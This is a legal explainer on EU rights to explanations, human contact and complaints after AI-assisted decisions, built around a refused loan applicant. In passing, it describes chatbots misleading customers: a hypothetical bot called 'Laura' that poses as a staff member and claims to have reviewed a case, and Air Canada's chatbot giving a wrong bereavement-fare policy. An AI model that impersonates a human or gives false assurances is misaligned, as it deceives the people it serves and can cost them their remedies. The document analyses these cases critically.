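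Article 86 therefore matters mainly for decisions in which a human took a real part. Kelder gives the example of a public body whose algorithm picks out people suspected of fraud for officials to investigate. If the officials do their work properly, Article 22 does not apply, but the people investigated would still want to know why the algorithm chose them. In such cases, the Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation, but job applicants generally have no such right. If software ranks an applicant 180th out of 200 and a recruiter then reads her CV and rejects her, Article 86 could give her an explanation of the ranking's role that the GDPR may not, provided the software is new enough for the Act to apply.

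## The right to reach a human at the organisation that used the AI

Suppose the bank explains its refusal, and the loan applicant sees that the scoring system counted her parental leave as unemployment. She has a letter from her employer that proves the mistake. But the bank's email came from a no-reply address, and the chatbot on its website doesn't address her question about the refusal, so she has nobody to send the letter to.

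She needs a *human contact point*, a named or reachable person at the organisation with whom she can raise her dispute. A staffed phone line works even if she does not know who will answer. A name in a privacy notice is little help if nobody answers the number listed with it.

The person at a contact point may only be able to listen and pass her message on, whereas a reviewer can change the result. In a small bank the same employee may do both, but a law that guarantees contact does not by itself guarantee a review. A bank can also offer a review without any contact, for example by having an officer reopen her file after she fills in a web form. That may be enough if the employer's letter settles the matter. It works less well if the officer misreads the letter, because without contact she won't learn of the mistake and can't correct it.

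### No general right in the AI Act

The AI Act does not give people a general right to contact a human at the organisation that used an AI system. The people who oversee a system under Article 14 do not have to take calls from applicants, and a bank can send an explanation under Article 86 by post. Providers must put a contact address on a high-risk system or in its documentation, but applicants never see either.

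The nearest provision is Article 27, which requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, the assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm, and how human oversight will work. It must also set out what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its "arrangements for internal governance and complaint mechanisms".

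The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It therefore covers the bank, but normally not a private employer that uses AI to filter CVs, even though that software is also high-risk.

Article 27 requires a description of complaint mechanisms but does not specify what they must be like. The bank has to send its results to the market surveillance authority, so writing "none" would very likely prompt questions. But it could describe a web form where software answers the complaints. The article also does not entitle the applicant to see the assessment. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, has to develop a questionnaire for these assessments. A question about who answers complaints, and with what powers, would add a good deal to the article.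 The assessment duty applies only from December 2027.

Data protection law also provides a contact, though one with a limited role. Public authorities, and companies whose core business involves regular, large-scale monitoring of people, must appoint a *data protection officer* to advise them and check their compliance with the GDPR. A bank will normally have one. Anyone may contact the officer about the use of their data, and the bank's privacy notice must explain how. The officer could press the bank to correct the applicant's employment record, but should not decide on loans, because the GDPR forbids giving the officer tasks that conflict with the supervisory role.

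### General consumer law and its gap

Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, a blog series by the law firm Covington, notes that the Commission's review of consumer law found no right to human contact that applies across all sectors. The Consumer Rights Directive comes closest, requiring traders to give consumers a telephone number and an email address that allow quick and efficient communication before they enter into most contracts.

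Whether a chatbot can satisfy this duty is disputed. Inside Privacy concludes that chatbots cannot replace "mandatory human contact options". *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, published by the software company Unless, interprets the case law as allowing a chatbot on one condition. The main ruling, from 2019, concerned Amazon, and the Court of Justice was not asked about AI. It held that a trader did not always have to offer a phone line and could use other means, such as instant messaging, if consumers could reach the trader directly, quickly and effectively.

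Unless also quotes an older version of the directive, which required traders to give a phone number and email address only "where available". Since May 2022 they have had to give both. But the newer wording does not expressly require a human to answer the phone, so Inside Privacy's conclusion goes further than the text. The better argument for that conclusion is that a number leading only to a machine that cannot handle a dispute does not allow efficient communication.

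### Sectoral laws

People have stronger rights in some sectors. Four of the laws below take effect through national legislation or apply in only one country, and one is still a proposal.

| Law | Who can use it | Access to a person | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 12 | Users of online intermediary services | A contact channel that is not purely automated | Fully applicable since 17 February 2024 |
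| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Users of online platforms, except most small ones | A complaint decided under the supervision of qualified staff | Fully applicable since 17 February 2024 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | People who work through digital labour platforms | A contact person, written reasons and a review | National laws were due on 2 December 2026; some are late |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Consumers whose credit check involves automated processing | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review | Applies from 20 November 2026 through national laws |
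| Directive (EU) 2023/2673 | Consumers offered financial services at a distance | Human intervention if the trader uses online tools | Applies from 19 June 2026 through national laws |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service | Customers of large companies and basic services | A human agent on request | In force; companies have until late December 2026 to adapt |
| Digital Fairness Act | Consumers generally | Communication with a human in customer service | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

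The Digital Services Act deals with contact and review in separate articles. Article 12 requires services to let users communicate with them directly and rapidly, by a means that users can choose and that does not rely solely on automated tools. Whoever replies need not have any power over the user's account. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that the social network X had breached this article in its dealings with a user whose account it had made harder to find.

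Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge about decisions such as removing a post or closing an account. The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must send a reasoned answer that mentions out-of-court dispute settlement. Complaints must be decided "under the supervision" of qualified staff, which is a fairly loose standard. Software could prepare thousands of answers while a few employees check samples, and a platform would probably argue that this complies. Users also need a way to make their case, but in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let them add explanations or evidence.

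**Platform work.** The Platform Work Directive has the most detailed contact rule of these laws. If a delivery app suspends a courier's account, the courier can ask for an explanation and discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person. That person must have the competence, training and authority for the job. The platform also owes the courier written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. A separate provision requires a human to take the decision to suspend an account in the first place, so the courier gets a review even if the first decision was human. (Article 11 excludes some self-employed people who count as business users under a 2019 regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaint procedure.)

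Two weeks is a short legal deadline, but someone who earns €500 a week through the app may lose €1,000 while waiting. The platform does not generally have to restore the account during the review, though it must offer compensation if it cannot correct a wrongful decision.

Many couriers may not have these rights yet. In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee* (undated) reports that Hungary had taken no steps. The rights may also differ between countries, because the directive sets minimum standards and leaves much of the implementation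 to governments, as *A window of opportunity at risk* explains in its analysis of the German debate.

A late law matters because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier in a country without the necessary law cannot simply cite Article 11 against the app company. The courier can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, and may in some cases claim damages from the state.

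**Credit and other financial services.** The Consumer Credit Directive goes further than a contact point by letting the car loan applicant request a review. A lender that refuses credit must also tell the consumer if it used automated processing, and how to contest the result. If her country has passed the law implementing the directive and the bank refused her after 20 November 2026, the bare refusal email broke that law. The directive sets no deadline for the review, so it may come too late for someone whose car dealer will hold the car for only a week.

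Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as an investment account opened through an app. If the trader explains its products through online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the consumer can ask for a human before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The human has to use the same language as the pre-contractual information. This is mainly a right to have a product explained, and it does not entitle a rejected customer to a new decision. It generally does not apply where other EU legislation, such as the Consumer Credit Directive, has its own rules on explanations.

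Ireland appears to have missed the June 2026 date. Wilson reported on 3 July, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*, that the Department of Finance was implementing the rules and that "shoppers" would soon be able to ask for a human. The department's involvement suggests that these were the rules on financial services. If so, they will not cover a dispute with a clothing shop's chatbot.

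The Spanish law is broader because it covers ordinary customer service. It applies to basic services such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications, and to large companies in other sectors. These companies may not rely on automated systems alone, and customers can ask to speak to a person. The law also limits waiting times for calls. Without that limit, a company could comply by offering a human agent after a two-hour wait. Companies normally have 15 working days to resolve a complaint. Separate complaint rules also apply to banks.

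### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would give consumers the right to communicate with a human in customer service, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* lists "the inability to reach a human interlocutor for customer service" among the problems the act is meant to address.

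The proposal is for a regulation, which applies directly, so consumers would not have to wait for their governments to act, as couriers now do. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would replace 27 sets of national rules on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that it would apply 12 months after entering into force, which the blog considers short. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. But Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions and may change the text considerably.

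DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, had argued against such legislation before the proposal appeared. It pointed out that financial services already have rules on human interaction and that the AI Act covers chatbots in high-risk areas. It wanted better enforcement of existing law instead of overlapping new duties. The point about overlap is fair for lenders, which already face two directives on human intervention, but a customer of an airline or an online shop has no comparable EU right. The AI Act is a poor substitute even in high-risk areas, because it gives nobody a right to reach a human.

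On its face, a right to "communicate" with a human is only a right to contact one. Unless the final text also requires that person to have some authority, companies could comply by hiring people who have no power to change the outcome.

### How a working contact route runs

None of these laws describes the whole process from the first call to the answer. In the loan case, a good process might run as follows.

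The applicant rings the bank on Monday. The employee who answers gives her a reference number and confirms by email that the bank has received her complaint. She needs proof of the date because many legal deadlines, including the one-month limit for answering most GDPR requests, run from receipt.

The employee then identifies which decision the customer is disputing. This can be difficult because the bank may have refused the car loan and cut her overdraft limit in the same week, using different systems. If the employee records only "customer unhappy with credit score", a reviewer may spend an hour on the wrong decision.

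Next, the employee opens the file, which should contain the application, the score, the main deductions and a record of what any officer did. Some of this may no longer exist. Once the high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. If a job applicant challenges a rejection after seven months, the employer may have already deleted the log. Banks have to keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires.

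The employee does not need the power to approve the loan, but should be able to prevent further harm while someone with that power reviews the case. At the bank, this could mean keeping the application open at the interest rate originally quoted. On a delivery app, it could mean restoring the courier's account unless there is a safety concern. The employee should also tell the applicant who will make the new decision and by when, so that she can check whether that person has received her case.

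The bank then answers in writing. A useful answer would show that someone read the employer's letter, for example by saying that the bank has accepted it, removed the deduction for unemployment and will now grant the loan. "We have carefully reviewed your case and our decision stands" does not show this. If the bank still refuses, it should give its reasons and tell her where she can take the dispute next, such as a data protection authority if she believes the bank's records are wrong.

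Managers can undermine all this by measuring the wrong thing. Companies use the *deflection rate* to track how many enquiries never reach their support staff, but according to Unless, it also rises when customers give up. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants open the bank's chat and 850 never reach an employee. The rate is 85% whether the chatbot helped all 850 or helped 500 while the other 350 gave up. The bank could find out which happened by asking a sample of them whether they got an answer. It has a reason to do so beyond good service, because the people overseeing the scoring system cannot learn from disputes that never reached anyone.

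### An agent who can only read out the screen

Suppose the applicant reaches an agent who sees "Score 412. Declined." and reads it out. The agent cannot see the deductions, add a note about parental leave or transfer the call to a loan officer.

Whether this is lawful depends on the sector. A social network could probably satisfy Article 12 of the Digital Services Act with such an agent, provided users can communicate rapidly and the agent does more than repeat automated messages. A delivery platform could not rely on such an agent, because its contact person must be able to discuss and clarify the reasons for the decision. That person need not have the power to reverse the decision, so they may have to tell the courier that the suspension looks wrong and that a colleague will decide.

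The agent alone is not enough for the car loan, because the Consumer Credit Directive entitles the applicant to a review and an agent who cannot forward her letter gives her no way to get one. The bank could keep the agent and add a way to transfer applicants to someone who can reopen the file. Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, it also requires this, because its safeguard of human intervention calls for a person who can change the decision.

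The Spanish law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act are harder to apply to this agent. Both respond to people's frustration at not getting past a machine, and a powerless human would technically end that frustration while leaving the dispute unresolved. A court might reasonably find that reading out a screen is not customer service, but legislators could avoid the argument by requiring that the agent can at least register the dispute and pass it to someone who can decide it.

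### A chatbot presented as staff

Suppose instead that a chatbot introduces itself with a photograph and the words "Hi, I'm Laura from the lending team". The applicant explains her parental leave, and the chatbot replies that it has looked into the case and the decision is correct.

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Giving the system a human name and photograph makes it harder to argue that the use of AI was obvious. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Unlike the high-risk rules, Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026, and it covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever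 is higher.

The duty falls on the provider, so it may be unclear who is responsible if the bank bought the chatbot. If the software company supplied it with a clear "AI assistant" label and the bank changed the label to "Laura", the software company could say that it designed the product correctly. The bank might count as a provider if it had the chatbot developed and put it into service under its own name, but that is less certain if it only changed the settings of a finished product. Even if the bank is not a provider, it would probably be misleading consumers under the existing law on unfair commercial practices.

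Laura may instead be a real employee who pastes in answers written by AI. The applicant is then communicating with a person, so Article 50(1) probably does not require a disclosure. But if Laura sends the answers without reading the file, the applicant is no better off than with the chatbot.

With disclosure, the applicant would know that she has not reached a human, but she would not be connected to one. Disclosure still matters for her other rights, because if she believes Laura is a loan officer, she may think she has already had her review and not pursue it further. The bank's records may then show a request for human intervention as resolved.

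### Moffatt: a wrong answer from a chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. In fact, the airline did not grant the discount after travel, as stated on a page linked in the chatbot's answer.

Moffatt did reach a human. He sent the airline a screenshot of the chat, and an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline would update it. The airline still refused the refund, and the result did not change until he went to a tribunal.

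In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

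The decision does not bind other courts, even in Canada, but its reasoning is hard to fault. A company chooses to let software answer its customers and saves money by doing so. If the company were not responsible for those answers, customers would have to check each one with an employee, which would defeat the purpose of the chatbot.

According to Inside Privacy, traders are similarly fully responsible under EU law for what they communicate through chatbots. It gives the new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, as an example, but that directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not an overpaid fare. Someone in Moffatt's position would have to rely on contract law, national liability rules or the law on misleading commercial practices.

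These rules compensate people for acting on a wrong answer, but they would not usually get the car loan applicant her loan. Suppose the bank's chatbot tells her that her loan is approved, she pays a non-refundable €500 deposit on the car, and the refusal arrives the next morning. She has a good case for recovering the €500 if she can prove what the chatbot told her, as Moffatt did with a screenshot. If the bank let customers save a dated copy of the chat, they would not need to remember to take a screenshot.

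## Complaints to a market surveillance authority

The applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority if the bank ignores her letter about her parental leave, or if it approves her loan but keeps using software that counts parental leave as unemployment.

Her right to do so comes from Article 85, which is two sentences long as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain, even if it does not affect them, so a consumer organisation, a rival software company or a journalist could complain about the scoring system too. The right can be this broad because it entitles complainants to so little. The authority must take a complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under a procedure set up for complaints.

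### What a complainant can expect

Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the Market Surveillance Regulation, sets out the details (consolidated text in EUR-Lex, 2024). The EU wrote it mainly with physical products in mind. Authorities cannot test every product on sale, so Article 11 requires them to choose what to check according to risk. It lists five factors, including a product's possible hazards and the company's past record. Consumer complaints come under the fifth, together with media reports and information from other authorities and companies. A complaint about the scoring system is therefore one reason to inspect it, which the authority weighs against everything else it could inspect.

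Authorities must have a procedure for following up complaints, so they cannot ignore them. National administrative law may also require them to reply. But neither Article 85 nor the regulation's rules on checks and corrective measures set a deadline for handling a complaint, require a ruling on the complainant's own case or provide for compensation.

The company under investigation has much stronger rights than the complainant. Under Article 18 of the regulation, the authority must state the exact grounds for any measure, tell the company how to challenge it and, except in urgent cases, give the company at least 10 working days to comment beforehand. This imbalance makes sense for a product such as a kettle, because a recall can ruin the manufacturer, while a customer who reports a fault has usually lost little and can get a refund from the shop. It makes less sense for a refused loan, where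 the complainant may have as much at stake as the company.

The legislature's position, set out in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI systems, and that the right to complain adds to them. This is a fair answer to a borrower, but a poor one to a job applicant who has no right to a human review.

### What the authority can do

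An authority that takes up a complaint can find out far more than the complainant could. It can demand technical documents and access to embedded software, inspect business premises without warning, obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 74* also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

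In the loan case, the authority might not need the system's code. It could have the system score 1,000 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one applicant in each pair took a year of parental leave. If the leave lowers the score by about 50 points in nearly every pair, the authority has found the fault. The applicant could never run such a test, and an officer reviewing her file would have no reason to.

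If the authority finds an infringement, it must require the company to correct it within a set period. The company may have to bring the system into compliance, stop selling it, recall it or make it unusable. If the company does not act, the authority must ensure that the system is withdrawn from the market or its sale restricted. Article 79 of the AI Act gives companies no more than 15 working days to correct a non-compliant system that presents a risk. That period starts only when the authority orders the correction, and there is no fixed deadline for issuing the order.

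It is unclear whether an authority could also order the bank to reopen old refusals, so applicants cannot rely on a complaint to achieve this. The regulation's list of corrective actions is open-ended and includes alerting "end users at risk". An authority could argue that this covers refused applicants. The bank would probably reply that it is itself the end user of the scoring software, and that the list is meant to correct products, not past lending decisions.

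Fines, which do not go to the complainant, can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other infringements. The list of provisions that carry the €15 million ceiling omits Article 86, so the penalty for refusing someone an explanation depends on national law. Blinn (2026), in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, a statement to the German parliament for the consumer federation vzbv, asked the legislature to clarify that authorities must enforce Article 86, because the explanatory notes to the German bill did not mention it among their tasks. In the AI Omnibus, however, the European Parliament and Council allowed the AI Office to fine the companies it supervises for infringing any applicable provision, including those not on the list, such as Article 86.

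### When a complaint concerns discrimination

Far more women than men take parental leave, so the applicant may suspect sex discrimination. Many countries have an equality body that handles such cases, but its staff may have no way of knowing how the scoring software works.

Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain information and documentation created or maintained under the Act if they need it for their work. The original article gave them access to documentation on high-risk systems in Annex III and required them only to inform the market surveillance authority of each request. Since the AI Omnibus, the article no longer mentions Annex III, and these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority. The authority must give them access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the material from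 the provider or deployer. If the documents are not enough to settle the matter, the public body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system.

The new route adds an intermediary, which may cause delays, but a company will find it harder to stall an authority that can search its offices. Equality bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. The larger difficulty is that providers of credit-scoring systems do not have to produce the Act's technical documentation until December 2027, so for now there may be little for an equality body to request.

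### Which authority to ask

The Act divides the work among several kinds of authority, depending mainly on who uses the system and for what.

| System | Authority |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems that banks, insurers and other regulated financial institutions use for their services | The national financial supervisor, unless the country has chosen another authority |
| High-risk systems for policing, migration, border control, justice and elections | A data protection authority or an equally independent body |
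| High-risk systems in products such as medical devices and lifts | Normally the authority that already checks those products |
| Systems that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that a general-purpose model's own developer built | The AI Office, with some exceptions |
| Most other systems, such as those for recruitment and education | The authority that each country designates |

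The applicant's complaint would therefore normally go to the financial supervisor. In a country with several authorities, she could first ask the *single point of contact*, which the government must designate for the public and other countries' authorities.

That contact may be hard to find. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. In April 2026 the list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* gave contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, and the designations in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were not yet final. The other 19 entries, including those for France, Germany and Poland, were blank. Some of those countries may still have had an authority, because the Commission was still considering notifications from governments, and Germany has since filled its gap. Even the listed contacts were hard to guess. Italy's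 was the cybersecurity agency, Latvia's was the consumer protection centre and Ireland's was a government minister.

Some disputes involve two authorities. Suppose an employer shortlists candidates with a ranking tool built into LinkedIn, one of the very large platforms. The AI Office alone supervises LinkedIn as the tool's provider. The employer is a separate company, so a national authority supervises how it uses the tool. A rejected candidate who thinks that the tool is biased and that nobody at the employer oversaw it would have to complain to the AI Office about the bias and to the national authority about the missing oversight.

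### Germany's central complaints office

Germany tries to save people from having to work out which authority should receive their complaint. Its implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), lets anyone complain about any infringement of the AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The agency became the complaints office, single point of contact and general market surveillance authority on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

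If the applicant lived in Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur would forward her complaint about the bank to BaFin, the financial supervisor. It would have to tell her that it had done so and that BaFin was now responsible. If she alleged discrimination, the Bundesnetzagentur would also have to send the complaint to any competent body with powers under Article 77. If a mobile phone operator had refused her a contract because of the same software, the Bundesnetzagentur would probably have kept the complaint, because BaFin is responsible only for financial firms.

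BaFin would then decide what to do with the complaint. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Market surveillance*, the agency follows up complaints and takes them into account when it plans checks and inspections. This is consistent with Article 85, but it means that a complainant may never see a direct result.

Blinn welcomed the central office but criticised what would happen after it forwarded a complaint. Under the bill, the authority receiving it could contact the complainant by any means, including letter or fax, and people might be passed from one office to another. Germany's Digital Services Act law does this better by keeping the Bundesnetzagentur as the complainant's contact throughout the procedure, and Blinn wanted the same for AI complaints. An earlier draft of the bill had also required the complaints system to be easy to access and use, but the government deleted this, leaving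 only a reference to the technical rules on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Germany gave supervision of AI in policing, migration and justice to a chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur rather than to its data protection authorities. The chamber consists of the agency's president and vice-presidents, who may not take instructions from anyone in this role. It must report to parliament every year, and its first report, covering 2026, is due by 31 March 2027. The states supervise AI systems in their own public bodies, so a complaint about software in a state school or a city welfare office goes to an authority under state law.

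If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority's AI system infringes the Act, it may enforce the Act only with the agreement of the Federal Ministry of Finance. If the two cannot agree by a deadline that the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case. A taxpayer's complaint about a tax authority could therefore end up with the ministry responsible for that authority. The government's bill also ruled out fines against public bodies, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Without fines, an authority that orders a public body to correct its software has less leverage if the body delays.

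### The AI Office's online form

The AI Office takes complaints through a web form, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. Complainants must name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They receive a reference number for later correspondence, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint falls outside its remit. With the complainant's consent, the Office may pass the complaint to a national authority or a body that protects fundamental rights.

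The form is only for systems that the AI Office supervises. Under the amended Article 75, national supervisors remain responsible for some AI systems that financial institutions provide, even if the institution also developed the underlying general-purpose model. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, noticed that the form's list of exclusions does not mention this. Few banks develop such models, so the omission will rarely matter, but a customer who relied on the list could send a complaint to the wrong authority.

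Complainants must give their name and contact details. The Commission says it needs these to assess and handle the complaint, and that it treats complaints confidentially. However, a company facing a decision has a right of access to the AI Office's file. That right does not cover confidential information, so the company may well not see the complainant's name, but the amended Act does not expressly guarantee this. Someone still looking for work might therefore hesitate to complain about a large recruitment platform.

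In November 2025 the Commission opened an anonymous reporting channel for people with a professional connection to AI providers, such as employees, contractors and shareholders, so a rejected candidate can't use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). She could instead ask a trade union or consumer organisation to complain in its own name, since Article 85 is open to organisations. The organisation would have to describe the case without identifying her, which is easier if it has collected several similar ones.

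The AI Office can demand information from a company based on a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation, but it has no deadline for telling the complainant whether it will. But if a national authority asks it to look into a suspected infringement and gives the facts and the provisions concerned, the AI Office must reply within four months, saying either that it will act or why it will not. If it acts, it must also report major developments and the outcome. A complainant might therefore do better to persuade the national authority to make the request, though the reply would go to the country's single point of contact rather than to her.

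If a company under investigation offers commitments that the AI Office considers sufficient, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case without a finding against the company. If the company breaks them, it can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and infringements and name the parties. Publication may be the most useful part for a complainant, because a published finding that a ranking tool was faulty would be valuable evidence in her dispute with the employer.

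### What people can complain about before December 2027

The bank has no duty to assign competent overseers until December 2027, so an authority cannot find it in breach of that duty before then. However, the AI Omnibus did not suspend obligations that already applied, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out.

The prohibitions are the most important of these. An employee can complain if an employer uses AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. Since 2 December 2026, people can also complain about apps that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. Market surveillance works well here because the victim probably wants an authority to have the app taken down more than anything else, and an authority can do that.

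A credit score could fall under the ban on social scoring if it penalised people for behaviour unrelated to borrowing, such as whom they follow on social media. A score based on income, employment and payment history is unlikely to be banned, even if the software misreads parental leave.

Transparency duties are the other main ground for a complaint. The applicant can complain today that the bank's chatbot posed as a human employee, Laura from the lending team, but she probably can't yet complain that nobody oversees the software that scored her. A complaint that the bank refused her an explanation would probably fail too, because Article 86 is unlikely to cover the bank's system yet.

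Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Individuals cannot use the AI Office's form to complain about breaches of these duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* offers a separate procedure for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. A company that makes loan software could use it if the model's developer withheld information the company needed to build the software properly.

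Even after December 2027, an authority may have to reject a complaint about an older scoring system that is still exempt. Anyone preparing a complaint should therefore try to find out when the system first came onto the market. The bank may not say, but the authority can demand this information from the provider.

### One complaint and many decisions

The best argument for Article 85 is that one complaint can lead to a correction that protects many people. In the earlier example of a lender, correcting one fault in the software prevented about 1,000 wrong refusals in the next batch of applications, far more than reviews on request put right. A review at one bank cannot help the customers of another, but an authority can go to the provider. If ten lenders of that size use the same software, a single correction prevents about 10,000 wrong refusals. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation,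 once an authority in one member state has decided that a product is non-compliant, authorities in the others must also presume that it is, unless their own investigation shows otherwise.

The model also helps people who never learn that something went wrong, because an organisation can complain about a pattern it has noticed without finding a victim willing to come forward.

But the authority depends on information from people who have little to gain by providing it. The Commission calls individuals' complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcing the Act. To write a useful one, the applicant would have to obtain an explanation, compare it with her records, work out which provision the bank or the software company may have infringed, and find the right authority. If her complaint succeeded, it would mainly help the next woman who takes parental leave and applies for a loan. Some people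 will complain out of public spirit, but many will understandably spend the time on their own case. Requiring the authority to tell complainants the outcome, with brief reasons if it decides not to act, would take little work and give people more reason to complain.

Selecting cases by risk also disadvantages complaints about errors that affect few people. If a credit agency has confused the applicant with a bankrupt person of the same name, she may be the only person affected. An authority with limited staff would be right to investigate something else first, and it might never get to her complaint.

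Requiring market surveillance authorities to rule on every complaint would solve this but create a staffing problem. Blinn reported that the German government had cut the planned posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's work on the Act from 129 to 43. If 15 of those 43 people only investigated complaints, and each investigation took one person a month, they would complete at most 180 a year. A few thousand individual loan disputes would leave the staff no time to test software, which only they can do. It is reasonable to keep market surveillance authorities out of individual disputes, provided that people can take those disputes elsewhere.

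The applicant should therefore tell the authority what she knows about the software, especially if other parents have had the same experience, but she should not wait for an answer before pursuing her loan. Article 85 does not require the bank to suspend its decision while the authority looks into her complaint, and it does not extend the deadlines for any court claim she may have.

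## Complaints to a data protection authority, and the courts

A market surveillance authority may take note of the applicant's complaint about the scoring software and never rule on it. But a data protection authority must investigate how the bank used her data, tell her the result, and defend that result in court if she challenges it.

Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain to a data protection authority if they consider that an organisation has infringed the regulation in processing data relating to them. The loan applicant can complain that the bank recorded her parental leave as unemployment, that it did not explain the score, or that it denied her a human review under Article 22. Refusing to lend does not in itself infringe the GDPR. A journalist or a rival software company could not complain about her loan under Article 77, although they could under Article 85 of the AI Act.

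### From complaint to decision

The applicant can complain, normally for free, to the authority where she lives, works or where the infringement took place. A useful complaint can fit on a page if it states what the bank did, what she asked for and what the bank replied, with her employer's letter attached. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that Ireland's data protection commissioners advise people to "submit something short and to the point". Under Article 80, she can also ask a non-profit organisation to complain for her, and some countries let such organisations complain without anyone's mandate.

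The authority must investigate the complaint to the extent appropriate and tell her about its progress and outcome within a reasonable period. It can require the bank to hand over the file, the score and any record of what an officer did. If the bank and its customers are all in one country, that country's authority handles the case alone.

Cross-border cases take longer. The authority in the country where the company has its main EU establishment leads the case, which for many large technology companies means Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The authority that received the complaint remains the complainant's contact. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and the European Data Protection Board settles disagreements between them. If the complaint is rejected, the authority that received it issues the decision, so the complainant can challenge it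 in a local court.

An authority that finds an infringement can reprimand the company, order it to correct data or comply with a person's request, restrict or ban the processing, or impose a fine. For infringements of people's rights, fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The complainant gets none of this money, and the authority cannot award her damages or order the bank to lend to her.

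| | Market surveillance authority | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the AI Act | The person whose data the organisation processed, or a non-profit body |
| What it examines | Mainly the system and its provider's and deployer's duties | The use of personal data, in old systems as well as new ones |
| What it owes the complainant | To take the complaint into account | An appropriate investigation, news of progress and an outcome |
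| What it can order for one person | Uncertain | Correction, an explanation or human intervention |
| If it does nothing | Any remedy depends on national law | The complainant can sue it under Article 78 |

Article 78 lets the applicant sue the authority over a legally binding decision, including a rejection of her complaint. She can also sue if the authority does not handle the complaint, or does not inform her of its progress or outcome within three months. A letter saying that the investigation is continuing meets this requirement, so the authority can take longer than three months to reach a decision.

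### How closely courts check the authority

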